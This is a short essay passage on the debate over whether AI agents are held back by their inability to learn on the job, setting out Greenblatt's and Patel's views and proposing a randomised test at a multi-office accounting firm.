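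People disagree most about *data-hungry learning*. Greenblatt argues that something other than learning on the job limits agents on many useful tasks, and he thinks on most. His example is software engineering, where agents at the time couldn't match what people did in three hours. He blames general confusion and a lack of skill at working as agents, which more training could fix. He accepts that learning may be the limit for some jobs, such as the podcast work that Patel tried to hand over.

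METR's time horizons on software tasks have since passed 16 hours, though the models' weights still don't change after release. That progress supports Greenblatt's claim that the inability to learn on the job wasn't the main limit on those tasks. It also means his example no longer describes the leading agents, so this inability could now account for more of what still limits them.

Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that the most valuable information becomes available only after a model is released. He estimates that developers use 30% to 50% of their computation to run models for users, and that this currently does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares today's agents to a brilliant student who gets more and more classroom exercises but never an internship.

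Patel's argument is plausible for jobs that depend on local knowledge, but the field evidence for it is weak. According to Patel, no product yet keeps training a model on different things for different users, so field studies can't measure how much useful work such learning would add. Better learning could therefore matter a great deal even though current studies show little sign of it. The slow growth in profits adds little support for his argument, because slow reorganisation and expensive checking would produce it too.

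An accounting company with many offices could test the explanations against one another. It could give every office the same agent, then randomly choose some offices to get a tool that traces each entry to its supporting documents, some to have the agent trained on their own corrected books, and some to get a written guide to the local rules. The company would then count the staff hours each office needed before an independent auditor accepted its accounts. If the guide saved as much time as the training, missing context had held the agent back more than its inability to learn.
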